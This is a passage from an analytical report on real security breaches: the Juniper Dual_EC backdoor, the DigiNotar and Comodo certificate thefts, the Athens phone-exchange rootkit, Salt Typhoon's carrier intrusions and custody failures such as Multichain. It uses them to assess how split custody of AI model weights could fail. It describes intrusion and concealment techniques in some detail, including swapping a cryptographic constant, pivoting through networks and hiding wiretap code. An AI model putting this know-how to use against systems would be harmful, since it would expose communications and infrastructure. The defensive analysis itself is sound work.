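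Juniper blamed the intrusion on a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the country. Bloomberg, relying on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document its reporters had read, identified the group as APT 5, which security companies link to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to what it called arbitrary accusations without conclusive evidence. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because neither Juniper nor the security firm that helped it has published the findings.

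### "Nobody but us"

The NSA uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for a weakness that only the agency can exploit. The idea answers the obvious objection that criminals and foreign governments will find a backdoor too. Several other intelligence services had learned to break the weak algorithms in Crypto AG's rigged machines. Dual_EC was a much better design in this respect, because a foreign codebreaker who fully understood the weakness still could not exploit it without d.

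Earlier critics of such systems had worried mostly about theft of the secret key. In 1993, for example, the NSA proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, for which the government would hold a copy of every device's key. Anyone who stole those copies could have read everyone's messages. Juniper's intruders replaced Q, which changed the d that an eavesdropper needed, so they did not have to steal the original one. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who studied ScreenOS, calls this "rekeying" the backdoor. In a thread reproduced in Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, Green points out that the intruders had to change only 32 bytes.

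The argument against NOBUS is therefore that the access mechanism leaves an intruder much less to change. Adding secret decryption to a sound product normally requires extensive changes, which a reviewer may notice. In ScreenOS the intruders changed a constant that already looked random, and the device's output looked just as random afterwards. From the traffic alone, only someone who knew the original d could have detected the swap, by finding that d no longer worked. Some of the likely victims were American, since the Defense Department used NetScreen devices. In *Back Door in Juniper Firewalls*, Schneier quotes an early summary's conclusion that, if the NSA was not responsible for the change, an American backdoor effort had prepared the way for an attack on American interests.

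Defenders of exclusive access can reply that the intruders succeeded because Juniper failed to protect its source code. Anyone who can alter a manufacturer's software can add whatever they like. The secret password, for example, gave full control of the devices without using Dual_EC. According to a leaked document from 2011, the British agency GCHQ also had secret methods of attacking at least 13 NetScreen models. There is no sign that anyone stole or computed the d for Juniper's original Q, so on this view the exclusive access that Q provided was never broken.

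This reply is right about the immediate cause, but the password was less useful to the intruders than the altered constant. They had to connect to each device to use the password, and each login left a small record that they would have had to delete. With the altered Dual_EC constant, they could record traffic anywhere along its route and decrypt it later. Dual_EC was already in the devices, and it gave them an attack that was harder to detect and took less work, even if they could have done serious damage without it.

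It would also have been hard to protect Q better while keeping the access secret. Juniper could have asked outside experts to confirm in every release that Q had not changed, but it would have had to explain why Q mattered so much. A government that wants to hide its access has a reason to discourage questions about Q. The problem is smaller when the access is public knowledge, as it would have been with Clipper, although intruders have also taken over phone companies' legally required wiretapping systems.

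Exclusive access also lasts only as long as nobody else can compute d. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of classified systems to replace older encryption faster, after AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect some of the cryptography in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the algorithms the advisory lists that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already recommended larger curves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the government had still not named the affected algorithms two days after the advisory. If Valsorda is right, whoever has the new method and enough computing power may be able to work out d for every Q that ScreenOS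 used, and then decrypt VPN traffic recorded a decade ago.

### One supplier, many customers

The ScreenOS case is a single-party compromise: one company's product failed, to the benefit of two others in succession. The first was whoever knew d for Juniper's Q, if anyone did, and the second was the intruders. The intruders took over without needing the first party's cooperation or its secret.

Juniper's customers, however, shared the compromise, because every device running an affected version of ScreenOS used the same Q. NetScreen's buyers included major banks and nine of the top ten telecommunications companies. Two weight custodians with different owners, staff and premises could both have sent their shares through NetScreen VPNs, and an eavesdropper who recorded both connections could have decrypted them with the same d.

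## DigiNotar and Comodo: one intruder in more than one certificate authority

Like Juniper's intruders, the intruder who attacked certificate authorities (CAs) in 2011 needed access to only one company, but he obtained false certificates from two. Comodo, a large CA, caught him within hours, but he later had weeks to work at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Somebody then used one of his DigiNotar certificates to intercept the Google traffic of many people in Iran.

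### Nine certificates from Comodo

Comodo let partner companies check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. On 15 March 2011 an intruder got into one partner's account, created a user name for himself and ordered nine certificates, including some for Google, Yahoo and Skype. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), an internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately. Comodo revoked the certificates, marking them as invalid in the records browsers consult. The only certificate Comodo could confirm the intruder had received was one for Yahoo's login page, according to its *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011). When he first tested it, Comodo's server replied that it was already revoked.

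Comodo reported the attack to Mozilla about a day later. Mozilla updated Firefox to block the nine certificates but said nothing publicly until it had released the update on 22 March. It later called this silence the wrong decision. Mozilla had also considered advising users to stop trusting Comodo altogether, but feared this would break a significant part of the web.

### From a public web server to the signing keys

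DigiNotar sold certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures, and Dutch government services. The fullest account of the break-in is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT.

On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers through known flaws in their outdated software. He used them to bring in tools and take out data. One of the servers held a file with the password to a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed that server to connect to the database. From the office network he opened tunnels through a port normally used for encrypted web traffic, which let him view and control computers that had no direct internet connection. By 1 July he was in the secure network, which contained the servers that issued certificates. He experimented with their software for more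 than a week and issued his first false certificate, for Google's sites, on 10 July.

All eight of DigiNotar's CA servers belonged to the same Windows domain, a group of computers with shared administrator accounts. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that one user name and password therefore opened them all, and that the password was weak enough to guess by brute force. On paper, the company was well divided. Its network had 24 segments, staff could enter the CA server room only with a hand scan and a PIN, and two people had to approve each certificate request. But the firewall between the segments had 156 rules, including many exceptions. Fox-IT's final report counts all eight servers as compromised, although its detailed list of affected machines names only six.

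The two-person rule failed because staff applied it in a separate program, before a request reached the CA server. The server then signed the request automatically, so an intruder who controlled the server could skip the approval.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware device that would not release them unencrypted, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN. But many of the keys stayed active because the servers used them to sign regular lists of revoked certificates, so the intruder could use these keys even though he could not copy them.

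Only one authority on DigiNotar's servers could be ruled out as a source of false certificates. It issued certificates for card payments in shops. The intruder had broken into its server too and installed a password-cracking tool, but he could not sign anything without the authority's smartcard, which he could not reach over the network. DigiNotar told the investigators that the card had been in a vault throughout.

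### Forty-one days of silence

A daily test compared the certificates DigiNotar had issued with its office records. It should have caught the first false certificates within a day, but it was out of order until 19 July, when it ran again and exposed the intrusion. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. It hired a security firm and discovered that someone in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was valid. By the end of July it believed it had contained the problem.

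DigiNotar told neither the public nor the government. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the Dutch government learned of the incident only on 29 August, 41 days after DigiNotar did.

DigiNotar had missed one of the Google certificates, which no longer appeared in its records. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user there posted a warning he had seen in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and had rejected this one, while most other software trusted any certificate DigiNotar signed. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. Its software had no record of the original, so staff had to create a second certificate with the same serial number and revoke that.

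DigiNotar's silence probably did more harm than its slow detection. A warning on 19 July would have given browser makers 16 days to act before the mass interception began. They could have stopped trusting DigiNotar without knowing which certificates were false.

### What the two counts are based on

Fox-IT found all 531 known false certificates in the logs of two CA servers, 446 on one and 85 on the other. It recognised them by domain names that DigiNotar had no reason to certify, such as those of the CIA and Mossad. The investigators recovered 333 of the certificates. The other 198 are known only from log entries, which do not include the serial number that a CA needs to revoke a certificate.

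The true total may be higher. DigiNotar kept the logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and he had deleted records. On the server that issued government certificates, logging stopped for eight hours on the night he arrived. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary DigiNotar customer would not have stood out. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also found 236 serial numbers they could not match to any certificate. Most of these could belong to the 198 log entries, but more than 30 would remain unexplained. Those might be further false certificates, or the result of software errors and abandoned requests.

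The estimate of 300,000 victims comes from a different log. When a browser received a DigiNotar certificate, it usually checked with a DigiNotar server that the certificate was still valid. Between 30 July and 29 August, that server received 654,313 requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, with about 95% of the requests coming from Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never made the check. The log also does not show whose email the attackers read, although they could have captured passwords and the cookies that keep users signed in.

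DigiNotar's server answered each of those requests by confirming that the certificate was good. Under the standard it followed, this was the normal answer for any serial number that the CA had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began treating unknown serial numbers as revoked on 1 September. It could have found the Google certificate much earlier by searching the log of these requests for serial numbers missing from its records.

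### The end of DigiNotar

On 30 August, DigiNotar still insisted that its government certificates were safe, according to *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011). Three days later, Fox-IT found that the intruder had reached the server that issued them. *DigiNotar* (2013), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Security*, recounts that the interior minister held an emergency press conference in the middle of the night. The government withdrew its trust in all DigiNotar certificates and took over running the company. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post, a court declared the company bankrupt.

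Fox-IT never found a false government certificate. But the intruder might have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

Dutch authorities used DigiNotar's certificates for citizens' logins and for vehicle and property registration, among other services, and could not replace them immediately. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly stopped trusting them. The tax administration kept some of its certificates even longer, with extra security measures. Investigators could not copy the disks of two machines because the tax and customs service could not do without the machines. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how the government protected its digital communication with citizens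 and called for strong improvement.

Comodo, by contrast, survived. It caught the false certificates at once and reported them promptly, its own systems were intact, and it was too large to remove easily.

### The intruder's other claims

The investigators found the Persian phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", in a script on one of DigiNotar's servers. The same phrase had appeared after the Comodo attack. A copycat could have borrowed it, but in September someone calling himself Comodohacker, who had already claimed the Comodo attack, published a file signed with the private key of the false Google certificate. According to The Register's *DigiNotar hacker says he stole huge GlobalSign cache* (2011), the signature proved that he was at least in close contact with DigiNotar's attackers.

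Comodohacker described himself as a 21-year-old Iranian who sympathised with his government. The technical evidence also points to Iran. DigiNotar's intruder normally hid behind other computers, but on 24 July he once connected directly and corrected the mistake five seconds later. The exposed address belonged to an internet subscriber in Iran and had also been used to test a false Yahoo certificate. Comodo concluded that its own attack was probably the work of a state, partly because using the certificates required control over DNS, the system that directs users to websites. Fox-IT's account of the August interception weakens that reasoning. It thinks the interception most likely worked by feeding forged entries to DNS servers, which an attacker can do without running them. Fox-IT also left open whether the intruder was one person or several.

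He claimed to have broken into other CAs. CBS News quoted his boast that he still had access to "4 more so HIGH profile CAs", of which he named only GlobalSign. He also said he had hacked StartCom, the Israeli CA that WoSign later bought.

| Target | What he claimed | What others confirmed | Known false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo | Breaking into a reseller | The break-in, and a link to him | 9 |
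| DigiNotar | Breaking into the company | The break-in, and his access to a private key | 531 |
| StartCom | Control of the signing hardware | A break-in on 15 June 2011, but not that he was responsible | None |
| GlobalSign | Access to the whole server, with backups | A break-in at one public web server | None |
| CAs he did not name | Continuing access | Nothing | None |

The StartCom claim is plausible. Help Net Security's *Certification authority reports security breach* cites a StartCom executive who said the attackers wanted certificates for much the same websites as in the Comodo attack. Comodohacker said a manual check had stopped him at the last minute. If he was telling the truth, he failed at StartCom on 15 June and was inside DigiNotar's web servers two days later.

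GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates for nine days while Fox-IT helped it investigate his claim. In its final statement, published in Dark Reading's *GlobalSign* (2011), the company said it had found no sign that anyone had reached its certificate systems or customer data. The web server the intruder had entered was in a separate location and could not issue certificates.

### Why one weak authority was enough

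Any trusted certificate authority (CA) can vouch for any website, so careful work at StartCom and GlobalSign did not protect anyone from DigiNotar's false Google certificate. The intruder could try one CA after another until he found one with outdated software and a weak password.

Suppose four careful CAs each have a 5% chance of compromise and fail independently. An adversary who needs any one of them succeeds about 19% of the time. Adding one careless CA with a 50% chance of compromise raises this to 59%. If the adversary instead needs three of the five, the chance is only 0.7%, because the careless CA counts for at most one of the three. The careless CA still weakens the threshold scheme, since an adversary who needed three of the four careful CAs alone would succeed about 0.05% of the time.

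A rule that two CAs had to sign every certificate would probably have prevented the interception in Iran. By July the intruder had access only to DigiNotar, because Comodo had revoked its false certificates in March and browser makers had blocked them. Nobody can revoke a copied share of a secret in this way, so a share stolen in March would still have worked in July unless the companies had issued new shares.

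The intruder also gained much more access at DigiNotar, where he controlled the servers, than at Comodo, where he could only place orders through a partner's account. If each company had held one share of a secret, he might well have obtained DigiNotar's, but nothing in the Comodo incident suggests that he could have copied Comodo's. The two break-ins therefore show one adversary attacking separate organisations in turn, but not that he could have taken a share from each.

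### What public certificate logs changed

The DigiNotar investigators had to reconstruct the list of false certificates from records that the intruder had been able to alter. Public certificate logs keep a record of issued certificates outside the CA. The internet company Cloudflare, which runs some of these logs, describes the DigiNotar break-in as the wake-up call that led to them (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

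If browsers had required proof of logging in 2011, as the major ones do now, they would have refused the Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had submitted it to the logs. Google could then have seen it soon after 10 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began and seven weeks before the Gmail user's post. An attacker who moved faster could still use a certificate before anyone reacted. The logs also help only if someone reads them, and in Cloudflare's own case nobody did for a long time.

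Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Anyone who can impersonate the service can see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Croatia's Financial Agency (Fina), which is also a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. The contents of the certificates support this explanation, since they include a fictional company called TEST D.D. and domains such as testssl.finatest.hr.

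All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Fina revoked nine of them itself, some within minutes, but kept issuing more. The first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Three certificates were still valid then, including one issued in May.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates for their domains. But the alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because it had too many certificates for staff to review by hand and its filters were too poor to reduce the number of alerts. It misjudged two direct reports, on 2 and 3 September, before its staff saw a message on a public mailing list.

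Cloudflare's team picked up the message at 10:59 on 3 September, and by 21:27 Microsoft had told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. The logs provided reliable evidence that investigators could act on within hours, but they had not prompted anyone to investigate.

The harm was probably small. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not. An attacker would also have needed the private keys and access to a victim's traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

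Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require proof that a certificate was logged. Fina had logged its test certificates anyway, but someone planning to impersonate Cloudflare could have left such certificates unlogged, and that software would still have accepted them if it trusted Fina.

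## The Athens affair and Salt Typhoon: wiretapping systems used against phone companies

As far as anyone knows, the intruder who attacked Comodo and then its competitor DigiNotar never had full control of both. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state, got into at least nine large American phone and internet companies. It reportedly also reached the systems these companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Earlier, in 2004 and 2005, intruders used similar wiretapping software at Vodafone Greece to tap the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people. They attacked only one phone company, but the company, its equipment maker and the privacy regulator all failed to notice for months.

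### How a phone exchange copies a call

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, connected its calls through AXE exchanges, large computers made by the Swedish company Ericsson. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the fullest technical account of the case and is based largely on testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

An AXE exchange divides a lawful wiretap between two pieces of software. When a monitored phone makes a call, the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it to a line used by the police. The operator's staff enter each court order in the interception management system (IMS), which records it and instructs the RES to start the tap. The two systems keep separate lists, so an auditor can compare them. If the IMS lists 40 orders and the RES lists 41 taps, somebody has probably added a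 tap without an order.

Vodafone had only the RES, which came with a general software upgrade in early 2003, as Ericsson mentioned in an accompanying letter. Vodafone had not bought the IMS, which was an optional extra. It had little reason to, because Greece did not yet have a legal procedure for taps of this kind, according to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015). The exchanges could therefore copy calls, but Vodafone had no record of wiretap orders to check the copying against.

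An audit should have been simple, since the correct number of taps was zero. But the intruders also kept the numbers they tapped off the RES's official list. Buying the IMS might not have exposed them, because an auditor would have compared two lists that both left out the illegal taps.

### The implanted software

Telephone exchanges have to run for years without a restart, so Ericsson designed the AXE to accept changes while running. Its software had about 1,760 blocks, each with some spare space for corrections. To change what a block does, a technician replaces one instruction with a jump to new instructions in that space. The intruders used this ordinary repair method on 29 blocks, and their additions made the RES start taps directly.

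Much of the implanted software served to hide the rest:

- It stored the tapped numbers in a part of the memory that the exchange's other programs did not know about.
- It altered the command that lists active programs, so that the list left out the ones involved in interception.
- It probably altered the command that computes checksums, short codes that show whether a program has changed.
- It let the intruders switch off the exchange's log, along with the alarm that should have reported this, by typing a harmless-looking command in a particular way.

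A rootkit is software that changes a system and conceals the change. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no rootkit on a special-purpose machine like a telephone exchange before the one in Athens.

The exchange was a good place to listen because mobile networks encrypted calls only on the radio link between the phone and the base station, which left them unencrypted inside Vodafone's network.

The intruders installed their software on three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics opened on 13 August, and on a fourth in October. Whenever a tapped phone was in use, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones, and text messages gave the listeners the caller's location. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace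 activists and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody has found any recordings or established how many of the calls anyone listened to.

### Undelivered text messages

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software. The update interfered with text messages from another operator's customers, and the exchange automatically reported the failures. This was the fourth exchange, which the intruders had not been using to monitor anyone. The errors stopped the next day.

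Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's investigators examined the exchange's dumps, the regular copies it made of all its programs and data. They first found two areas of memory filled with phone numbers, then the programs that used them. These existed only as machine code, so the investigators had to reconstruct an approximation of the source code, which came to about 6,500 lines. On 4 March, 39 days after the first error, Ericsson told Vodafone that someone had installed unauthorised software. By then the taps had been in place for almost seven months. The public heard about them only on 2 February 2006, when the government held a press conference.

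Older dumps contained the same evidence, and investigators later used them to work out whom the intruders had tapped and when. Prevelakis and Spinellis conclude that Ericsson and Vodafone had all the information they needed long before the messages failed. Analysing call records might also have revealed that whenever certain politicians made a call, one of the same few prepaid phones received a call. Vodafone already analysed such records, but for marketing. On 11 February a routine upgrade erased the intruders' code from one exchange, three weeks before Ericsson reported finding any.

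### What the investigators lost

Vodafone's technicians isolated the code on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later said the company had to react immediately. Removing the code ended the taps but also prevented the police from locating the shadow phones while they were receiving calls.

Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders. But according to their timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson informed Vodafone. If the calls stopped because of the discovery, someone who knew about Ericsson's findings may have warned the intruders.

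Records that might have identified them also disappeared. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, to leave disk space for billing data. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers staff used to access the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and nobody had kept a backup, contrary to company policy. Vodafone also destroyed the visitors' books from one exchange site after the usual six months. The last person to enter the exchange before the messages failed had been issued a visitor's badge, so those books might have contained that person's name.

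Inside help would have made the operation easier, and the necessary skills were available in Athens. A local company, Intracom Telecom, had done much of Ericsson's AXE programming for 15 years, and one of the affected exchanges was on its campus. But there is no conclusive evidence against anyone at Vodafone or Intracom, and the intruders could have done the work remotely.

The greatest uncertainty concerns Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's head of network planning. On 9 March 2005, the day after the order to remove the code, his family found him dead in his apartment. The authorities treated the death as a suicide, but his family believes someone killed him because of what he knew. He had accepted the upgrade from Ericsson, so he could have helped the intruders or discovered them, but nobody has established that he did either.

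In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Greece had violated the right to life by inadequately investigating the death of Tsalikidis, a phone operator employee (*Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee*, 2017). According to the judgment, *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, the authorities' inadequate work made it difficult to determine whether anyone had killed him. Greek prosecutors then opened another inquiry. ThePressProject's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder* reports a firm conclusion in its headline but does not name the authority that reached it.

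Vodafone was the only party clearly penalized, at least formally. In December 2006 the Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined it €76 million for obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software. Vodafone rejected the decision and said it would appeal, according to EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*. In October 2007 the telecoms regulator fined it another €19.1 million (Belic 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*).

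### The case against an American official

The shadow phones had connected through four antennas in central Athens, in an area that included the American embassy. Greek investigators later traced four of the phones to a shop in Piraeus. Someone had moved the SIM card from one of them into a phone registered to the embassy, and investigators found more than 40 calls between the phone and the embassy. In February 2015 a magistrate ordered the arrest of a former embassy official on espionage charges. Protothema's *Ex-US embassy official charged in wire-tapping scandal* identified him as "William B.", and The Intercept identified him as William Basil, a CIA officer.

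The Intercept also quotes an unnamed former American intelligence official who described the taps as an NSA operation. He said the Greek government secretly approved them as protection against terrorism during the Olympics. By his account, the NSA promised to remove its equipment afterwards, but left it in place and later switched it back on without telling the CIA's station chief. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden support part of this account, showing that the NSA sent a team to Athens for the Games and, while preparing for them, broke into the networks of Greek communications providers.

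The SIM card is good evidence of a link to the embassy. It does not show who wrote or installed the software, and the claim that the Greek government agreed depends on anonymous sources. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment. Statewatch's *GREECE* reports that a prosecutor proposed putting Basil on trial in October 2016, but that his whereabouts were unknown. His relatives told The Intercept that he loved Greece and would never have spied on it.

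### Three organisations and no one checking

Vodafone, Ericsson and ADAE were separate organisations, and each could reasonably have assumed that another was watching for illegal taps. Ericsson had told Vodafone what the upgrade contained and did not run the exchanges. Vodafone had not ordered a wiretapping system, so it had little reason to look for taps, and it relied on Ericsson's commands to check that the software was intact. ADAE had existed only since 2003. Even after the discovery, Vodafone went to the prime minister's office rather than directly to ADAE.

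Nobody regularly used a separate computer, which the intruders could not alter, to compare the software running on the exchanges with the software Ericsson had supplied. Adding a fourth organisation with the same outlook would not have helped. When Ericsson examined the dumps because of an unrelated complaint, it found the intruders' code within weeks. A developer that divides model weights among several custodians could leave the same gap if each custodian looks after its own share and nobody is responsible for checking all of them.

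*A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) summarises a broader lesson from the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, that built-in wiretapping attracts abuse. Dual_EC attracted abuse in much the same way at Juniper.

### Salt Typhoon and the nine carriers

The main official account of Salt Typhoon is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), issued jointly by 23 agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. The advisory dates the activity to at least 2021 and links it to three Chinese companies that supply China's army and its Ministry of State Security. It also warns that security firms' names for the group, including Salt Typhoon, may not exactly match the activity it describes.

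Estimates of the group's reach vary because their sources count different things. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Charter, Viasat and Windstream, and puts the total number of compromised companies in the hundreds. According to Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present in critical networks*, FBI official Brett Leatherman said the group had targeted more than 600 organisations in 80 countries and had been active since at least 2019. His figure may include organisations that the group failed to breach.

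The number of carriers, nine, is the most relevant figure here because they are separate companies in the same country, and several compete for the same customers. The intruders wanted phone records and intelligence on senior officials, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump during his 2024 presidential campaign.

Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that the group also breached lawful-intercept systems. The Greek case suggests two uses for this access. Control of the part that copies calls would let a spy listen to chosen people. The list of court orders might be even more useful to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which of its agents the police had discovered. A spy who breached one of these parts would not necessarily have breached the other.

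### What the carriers had in common

The carriers had different owners but used similar equipment. According to the 2025 advisory, the intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws, one dating from 2018, in routers and other network devices from makers such as Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The agencies had not seen the group use any flaw unknown to the manufacturer, so the carriers could have prevented at least some of the break-ins by updating their devices.

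Routers direct traffic between networks, which makes them useful to spies. The intruders sometimes configured them to send out copies of that traffic. Attacks on such equipment also bypass the security software that companies install on ordinary computers (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The carriers' networks were also connected despite their commercial rivalry, because phone companies must exchange traffic for their customers to call each other. The advisory describes how the intruders used trusted links between providers to move from one network to another. They even attacked devices whose owners did not interest them if those devices offered a route to someone who did.

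A large company can also be easy to enter because it has many devices, even if it shares no equipment or links with the others. Suppose a carrier has 1,000 exposed devices and keeps each one free of known flaws 99.9% of the time. If the devices fail independently, the chance that at least one is vulnerable at a given moment is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With nine such carriers, an intruder could enter at least five about 80% of the time. These figures are invented, but the group often attacked large numbers of devices at once, and an attacker who does that needs only one neglected device to get in.

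Salt Typhoon is therefore a case of joint compromise, because one state-linked group got into several separate organisations during the same campaign. Public sources do not establish that it was inside all nine carriers at the same moment, but the advisory says that the group sought persistent, long-term access, which makes considerable overlap likely. An intruder in a carrier's routers can see the traffic that passes through them, but would need to get further to copy a well-protected key or a share of one. The count of nine also cannot give a success rate, because it leaves out the carriers that kept the group out.

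### How T-Mobile found the intruders

T-Mobile nearly kept the intruders out. According to SC Media, its security team spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity and found them early enough to avoid a widespread breach. The security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable. T-Mobile faced the same adversary as the other carriers, so its security team evidently made a difference.

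The other carriers' discovery lag is harder to measure. The public learned of the American breaches in 2024, when the group had been active for at least three years according to the advisory and five according to Leatherman. But those dates refer to its operations worldwide, and it may have entered any particular carrier later. Investigators also still poorly understood how it first got in, which the advisory calls a "critical information gap".

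In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned the American government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years, until it came to light through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for its release, said in a statement quoted by Gallagher that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks.

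That is possible but hard to establish. One of the weaknesses the report described was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with each other. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used SS7 to get into the American networks, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. A law that dealt only with SS7 would therefore not have stopped them. A requirement to fix known flaws in routers would have had a better chance of stopping them if Congress had passed it and the carriers had complied in time.

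### Still in the networks

Governments have not declared the campaign over. The 2025 advisory included technical traces of the group from as late as that June, and CISA (2025) based its accompanying alert on investigations through July. The agencies urged network operators to keep searching for intruders and warned that the group might return to devices it had already attacked, so removing it once, as T-Mobile did, may not be enough.

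In August 2026, a bipartisan House of Representatives investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States, despite years of efforts to exclude them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one carrier's network appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon. This does not prove that the carrier helped the hackers, since internet traffic routinely crosses networks whose owners don't know its purpose.

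## Digital-asset custody where the separate key holders were not separate

Salt Typhoon had to find a way into each phone company, but one break-in was apparently enough at Multichain, Bitfinex and Ronin. Services like these, which hold digital assets such as bitcoin, promise that several key holders must approve any transfer, so a thief would seem to need a way into each of several parties.

Digital-asset custody services use the same mathematics that a developer could use to divide model weights. Their security depends on the effective threshold, the number of separate targets an adversary must compromise to obtain the k keys or shares that a transfer needs. If the keys or shares are grouped by who or what controls them, the effective threshold is the smallest number of groups that together hold k. For example, if a transfer needs three of a wallet's five keys, and one firm holds two keys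 while three other parties hold one each, the effective threshold is two.

| Service and date of theft | Advertised threshold | What the thief had to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, August 2016 | 2 of 3 keys, held by two companies | One device, according to a disputed report |
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 keys | One company |
| Multichain, July 2023 | Several nodes, with no one-person control | One cloud account |
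| Bybit, February 2025 | Several signers | One supplier's software |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 key shares | One software flaw, present on many machines |

### Multichain: every node in one cloud account

Multichain ran a bridge, a service that lets people use an asset from one blockchain on another. It locked the original asset and, on the second blockchain, issued a token that the holder could later exchange for the original. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, a Singapore judgment on losses from the bridge's collapse, Mohamed Faizal (2024) compares the token to an IOU. The tokens lose their backing if somebody removes the locked assets.

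Multichain said a group of servers called MPC nodes, each with a share of the signing key, controlled the locked assets. Fantom Foundation, whose blockchain joined Multichain's bridge in November 2020, later sued over a promise in the user agreement that the nodes were "incapable of one-person control". The judgment does not state how many nodes existed or how many had to sign, but the promise made sense only if different people ran them.

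On 14 July 2023 Multichain's team admitted that one person had controlled all the node servers that held shares of its key. According to Blockworks' *Multichain*, the servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, who goes by the name Zhaojun. The owner of a cloud account can usually copy a server's disk or reset its passwords, so whoever controlled the account could probably collect every share, even if the cryptography worked as designed.

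According to the team, Chinese police had arrested Zhaojun on 21 May and taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases (lists of words that let anyone rebuild a wallet's keys). The team then found that it could no longer access the node servers. His family used information on his home computer to enter the cloud account, and gave engineers access only to fix specific faults. Users were already complaining that their transfers had not arrived.

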